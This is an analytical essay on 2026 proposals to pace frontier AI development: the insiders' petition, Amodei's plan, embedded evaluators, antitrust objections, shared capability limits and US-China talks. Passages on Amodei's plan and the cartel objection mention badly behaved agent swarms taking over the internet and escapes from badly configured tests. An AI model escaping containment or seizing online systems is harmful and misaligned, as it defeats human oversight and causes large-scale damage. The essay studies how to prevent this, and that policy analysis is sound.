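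A week later, employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta published a petition, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). It had 1,134 signers at launch, including Dario Amodei, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*, and later reached 1,386. The signers say that competition puts every company and country under intense pressure not to slow down alone. They want the US government to support an international effort to develop the missing tools for a slowdown, which are verification and enforcement, but they do not ask anyone to slow down yet.

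Fortune (2026) calls the petition's wording careful and slightly vague, perhaps because of the regulatory climate. Export controls had recently forced Anthropic to suspend two models for several weeks, and officials had made OpenAI delay the full release of a model. The US government could therefore already suspend or delay a product, but the petition is about the speed of research inside the companies.

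### Amodei's three steps

On 12 September, Amodei (2026) raised his assessment of the danger in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He wrote that AI had been advancing much faster since the summer because it was helping to build its successors. He also feared that within 6 to 12 months, a swarm of agents as badly behaved as OpenAI's but more capable could take over the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The risk of that much damage may not deter a race by itself, since Anthropic and OpenAI were each preparing to sell shares at valuations above a trillion dollars. But Amodei expects the possible damage to keep growing.

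He had thought a slowdown made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to teach researchers much about controlling powerful ones. He now thinks that an extra year or two of research on current models could greatly reduce the risk. His plan has three steps:

1. Each leading company gives outside evaluators lasting access similar to an employee's. Anthropic committed to this at once.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to unchecked progress, with help from their governments.
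3. Democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

For the third step, Amodei describes four levels of agreement, which DT Next's *Slowdown feasibility* summarises. The easiest is a ban on obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons. Testing models before release is harder, a speed limit on self-improvement is harder still, and a general slowdown or pause is the hardest. Amodei thinks a speed limit would take away little strategic advantage, and compares it to Cold War treaties that capped missiles but left each side its deterrent.

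The comparison answers part of Aschenbrenner's breakout argument. An actor that cheats by racing undetected for a year gains a lead worth a year of progress if its rival has stopped, but only about ten weeks if its rival has slowed by a fifth. A mild speed limit is therefore less tempting to break than a full stop, but it gives safety research less time to catch up.

### What the replies disputed

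*AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the four biggest labs all endorsed a slower pace within nine hours. The leaders who replied to Amodei accepted that the danger was serious and concentrated on verification. Altman promised to admit evaluators too, and said that companies could start giving each other confidence without waiting for a law or an antitrust exemption (quoted in The Indian Express' *Should frontier AI development slow down?*). Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right" and reshared his own proposal that rivals review each other's models before release. Demis Hassabis linked the plan to the standards body he had proposed in July, which would test models and might eventually coordinate a slowdown (Business Standard's *From AI race to AI brakes*). These statements do not commit Altman, Musk or Hassabis to the whole plan.

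Meta's Mark Zuckerberg and Nvidia's Jensen Huang did not join the replies that weekend, but on 29 September they signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI. IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord* describes its four layers: internal controls, a team that checks them, an outside auditor and a committee of the board. The accord isn't legally enforceable, although Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* reports that Trump called it "morally binding". It makes each company responsible for its own technology and sets no limit on speed, so it is better suited to dangers that a company can control alone than to those that arise from competition. The accord doesn't show which of the four quantities Meta or Nvidia would dispute.

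Trump objects to a slowdown partly because of the first-mover advantage. "Whoever wins super intelligence wins," he said at the signing, adding that there would probably be no second place. Even if he is right, a large enough shared danger could outweigh the temptation to accelerate, as in the model by Abraham and colleagues. His objection is also about China's conduct, because he fears losing ground to it.

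Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* quotes the Chinese state newspaper *Global Times*, which calls Amodei's proposal an attempt to hold back China's AI and preserve American dominance. Amodei does want to keep export controls on chips while seeking an agreement. A joint slowdown on those terms could preserve the American lead, which makes mutual restraint worth less to China than to the United States. In Roussel and colleagues' model, a laggard in that position may do better to race while the leader pauses.

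### The cartel objection

Competitors that agree to improve their products more slowly may save money at their customers' expense. Il Foglio observes that people would call such an agreement a cartel in any other industry. It considers Amodei's first step credible because evaluators are costly and restrict the company that admits them. The other two steps also restrict competitors, so a company could support them out of self-interest. Il Foglio doubts that preventing escapes from badly configured tests requires a global agreement. It recommends certified containment, rapid incident reports and full liability for negligent releases.

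The objection has a legal basis in the United States. The Sherman Act prohibits unreasonable restraints of trade, and a court could treat a slowdown agreement as a restriction of output. If restricting output is the agreement's only purpose, the agreement is illegal whatever its effects. If the restriction is part of a legitimate collaboration, a court weighs the benefits to competition against the harms. In *AI Pacing Agreements*, the law firm Holland & Knight expects courts to be more sympathetic to companies that invest jointly in safety research but set their own development timetables. Setting timetables separately would remove the main legal problem, but the companies would no longer be committed to slowing down together.

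Amodei asked for government mediation or antitrust waivers for this reason. But companies may not need an agreement. A company can admit evaluators without coordinating with its competitors, and in Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms that can see each other's progress may pace themselves without one.

A limit on the leading companies can leave them open to competition because it gives weaker companies time to catch up, as the follower does in Fudenberg and Koh's pacing strategy. Competition is at greater risk if the rules also impose fixed costs, such as licences and audits, that only large companies can easily afford. Microsoft's Satya Nadella supported independent auditors but warned against letting a handful of companies control AI.

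Share prices don't show whether a slowdown would work like a profitable cartel. Martin says in *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, an interview published by the Council on Foreign Relations, that AI stocks fell after the September announcements. A successful cartel should lead investors to expect higher profits, which would push its members' stocks up. But neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was publicly traded at the time, and a slowdown could hurt their suppliers even if it helped the two companies.

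### What embedded evaluators can see

In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that six METR staff would have access similar to an employee's. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. In November, OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Each organization works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

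Such evaluators can report incidents, check whether a company follows its own safety rules, examine how it trains unreleased models, and measure how fast it is progressing. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on 5 November, estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. Rivals therefore learned something about Anthropic's internal progress within weeks.

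They did not learn everything METR knew, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers go faster. Evidence that would reassure a rival about a company's pace may also help that rival speed up. METR works inside both companies, but each sees only what METR can publish about the other, and neither arrangement reveals anything about a third developer.

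Evaluators also cannot easily tell what a company would otherwise have done. Anthropic says it moved the start of its next model's pre-training, the first and most expensive stage of training, from November to January. Tech Trenches objects that nobody outside the company saw the original date. An evaluator might confirm when training starts but would need to see Anthropic's earlier plans to confirm the delay.

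Karpf (2026), in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, criticizes Amodei's comparison of embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks. The government can punish a bank that ignores its supervisors. No such penalty backs METR, so it can expose a breach but can't make it unprofitable.

### Two plans for shared limits

On 22 November Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed common limits that developers would not cross until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. He wants to measure progress partly by perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts the next piece of text, where lower is better (*OpenAI scientist proposes industry AI limits tied to model intelligence metric*, 2026).

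OpenAI published its own perplexity scores, although they help competitors judge its position. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, welcomes this but notes that perplexity covers only pre-training and is hard to compare between companies. On OpenAI's graph, GPT-5.2 scored little better than GPT-4, which was released almost three years earlier. This is because nearly all the progress between them came from later stages of training, so a limit based on perplexity alone would have missed it.

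*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 30 November 2026) outlines a law that would require risk assessments, outside testing and embedded evaluators, limit self-improvement and control the pace of frontier development. Companies would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to help build better ones. Anthropic has adopted a wait of only 14 days for itself and may lengthen it, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. The company has also used a delay in pre-training to move staff into security work and fix more than 18,000 security problems. Smaller research projects continue during that delay, as UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) points out.

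Hours later, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* proposed limits on how far AI may surpass people. These limits could rise as safety methods improve. OpenAI wrote that it had paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September, which put it at a real competitive disadvantage. It said that it makes such decisions without knowing whether other labs follow similar standards.

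The two plans differ mainly in who decides. Amodei would let public agencies or licensed testers block a dangerous model, while OpenAI relies on agreement between labs and names neither a verifier nor a penalty, as Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* reports. Leicht (2026) complained in mid-November, in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, that nobody knew what pacing would mean in practice. Both plans remain proposals, and neither yet specifies where the first limit should be.

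### What the United States and China have agreed

After Xi Jinping's state visit in September, the White House announced a hotline for reporting AI incidents and a US-China dialogue on AI. The presidents discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. According to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (December 2026), Trump said they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details, while China said in its account that AI should always remain under human control. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said they had also agreed that people must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America reported in November that no written statement released after the talks included such an agreement.

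Nothing announced so far limits how fast either country develops AI. A hotline may keep one country from mistaking an accident for an attack, and talks may build the trust that a stag hunt requires. But neither lets one country verify whether the other is secretly speeding up.

### Prisoner's dilemma or stag hunt?

Martin says that AI companies see their situation as a kind of prisoner's dilemma, because neither Anthropic nor OpenAI wants to slow down without assurance that the other won't take advantage. That description fits a stag hunt better, because in a prisoner's dilemma a company would do better by racing even if it knew the other would slow down. The table compares what we would expect from each game if it were played once.

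| Observation | Prisoner's dilemma | Stag hunt |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic drops its unilateral pledge to pause | Expected | Expected if it thinks rivals will race |
| Companies offer to slow down if rivals do | Sincere only if the deal would be binding | Can be sincere without a binding deal |
| Companies delay training without an agreement | Expected only if the delay brings other benefits | Expected if they trust their rivals to slow down too |
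| Anthropic asks for a law that binds everyone | Expected | Useful, but trust could be enough |
| OpenAI proposes shared limits without penalties | The limits would not hold | The limits could hold |

The refusal to slow down alone fits both a prisoner's dilemma and a stag hunt, though commentators often cite it as proof of a prisoner's dilemma. The offers to slow down together fit a stag hunt better, but they are weak evidence because a company that intended to race would also have reason to make them. Amodei writes that many recruits chose Anthropic because of its reputation for responsible practices, and that rivals became more interested in those practices as a result. A company can also gain if its offer persuades a rival to slow down or a government to trust it.

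Sacrifices are better evidence, especially if a company that intends to cheat would lose more by making them. Accepting embedded evaluators partly meets this test, since they might discover the cheating. A short delay is weaker evidence. Anthropic's latest models still came out before its shares began trading on 19 November, and the shares rose by about 7 per cent on the morning it publicised the delay. Index funds had to buy the stock that day, so the rise doesn't show that investors welcomed the delay, but it gives little sign that they considered it expensive.

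A company's response to learning that its rival has slowed down would be more revealing. In mid-September, OpenAI's largest planned training run was reportedly still on hold. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, which could look like taking advantage of the pause, although releasing a finished model is different from speeding up research. By 26 October, Anthropic had told prospective investors that it was delaying its own next training run. The two companies could have been matching each other's restraint, as in a stag hunt, but Anthropic said it wanted to protect the model from theft, so it might have waited whatever OpenAI did.
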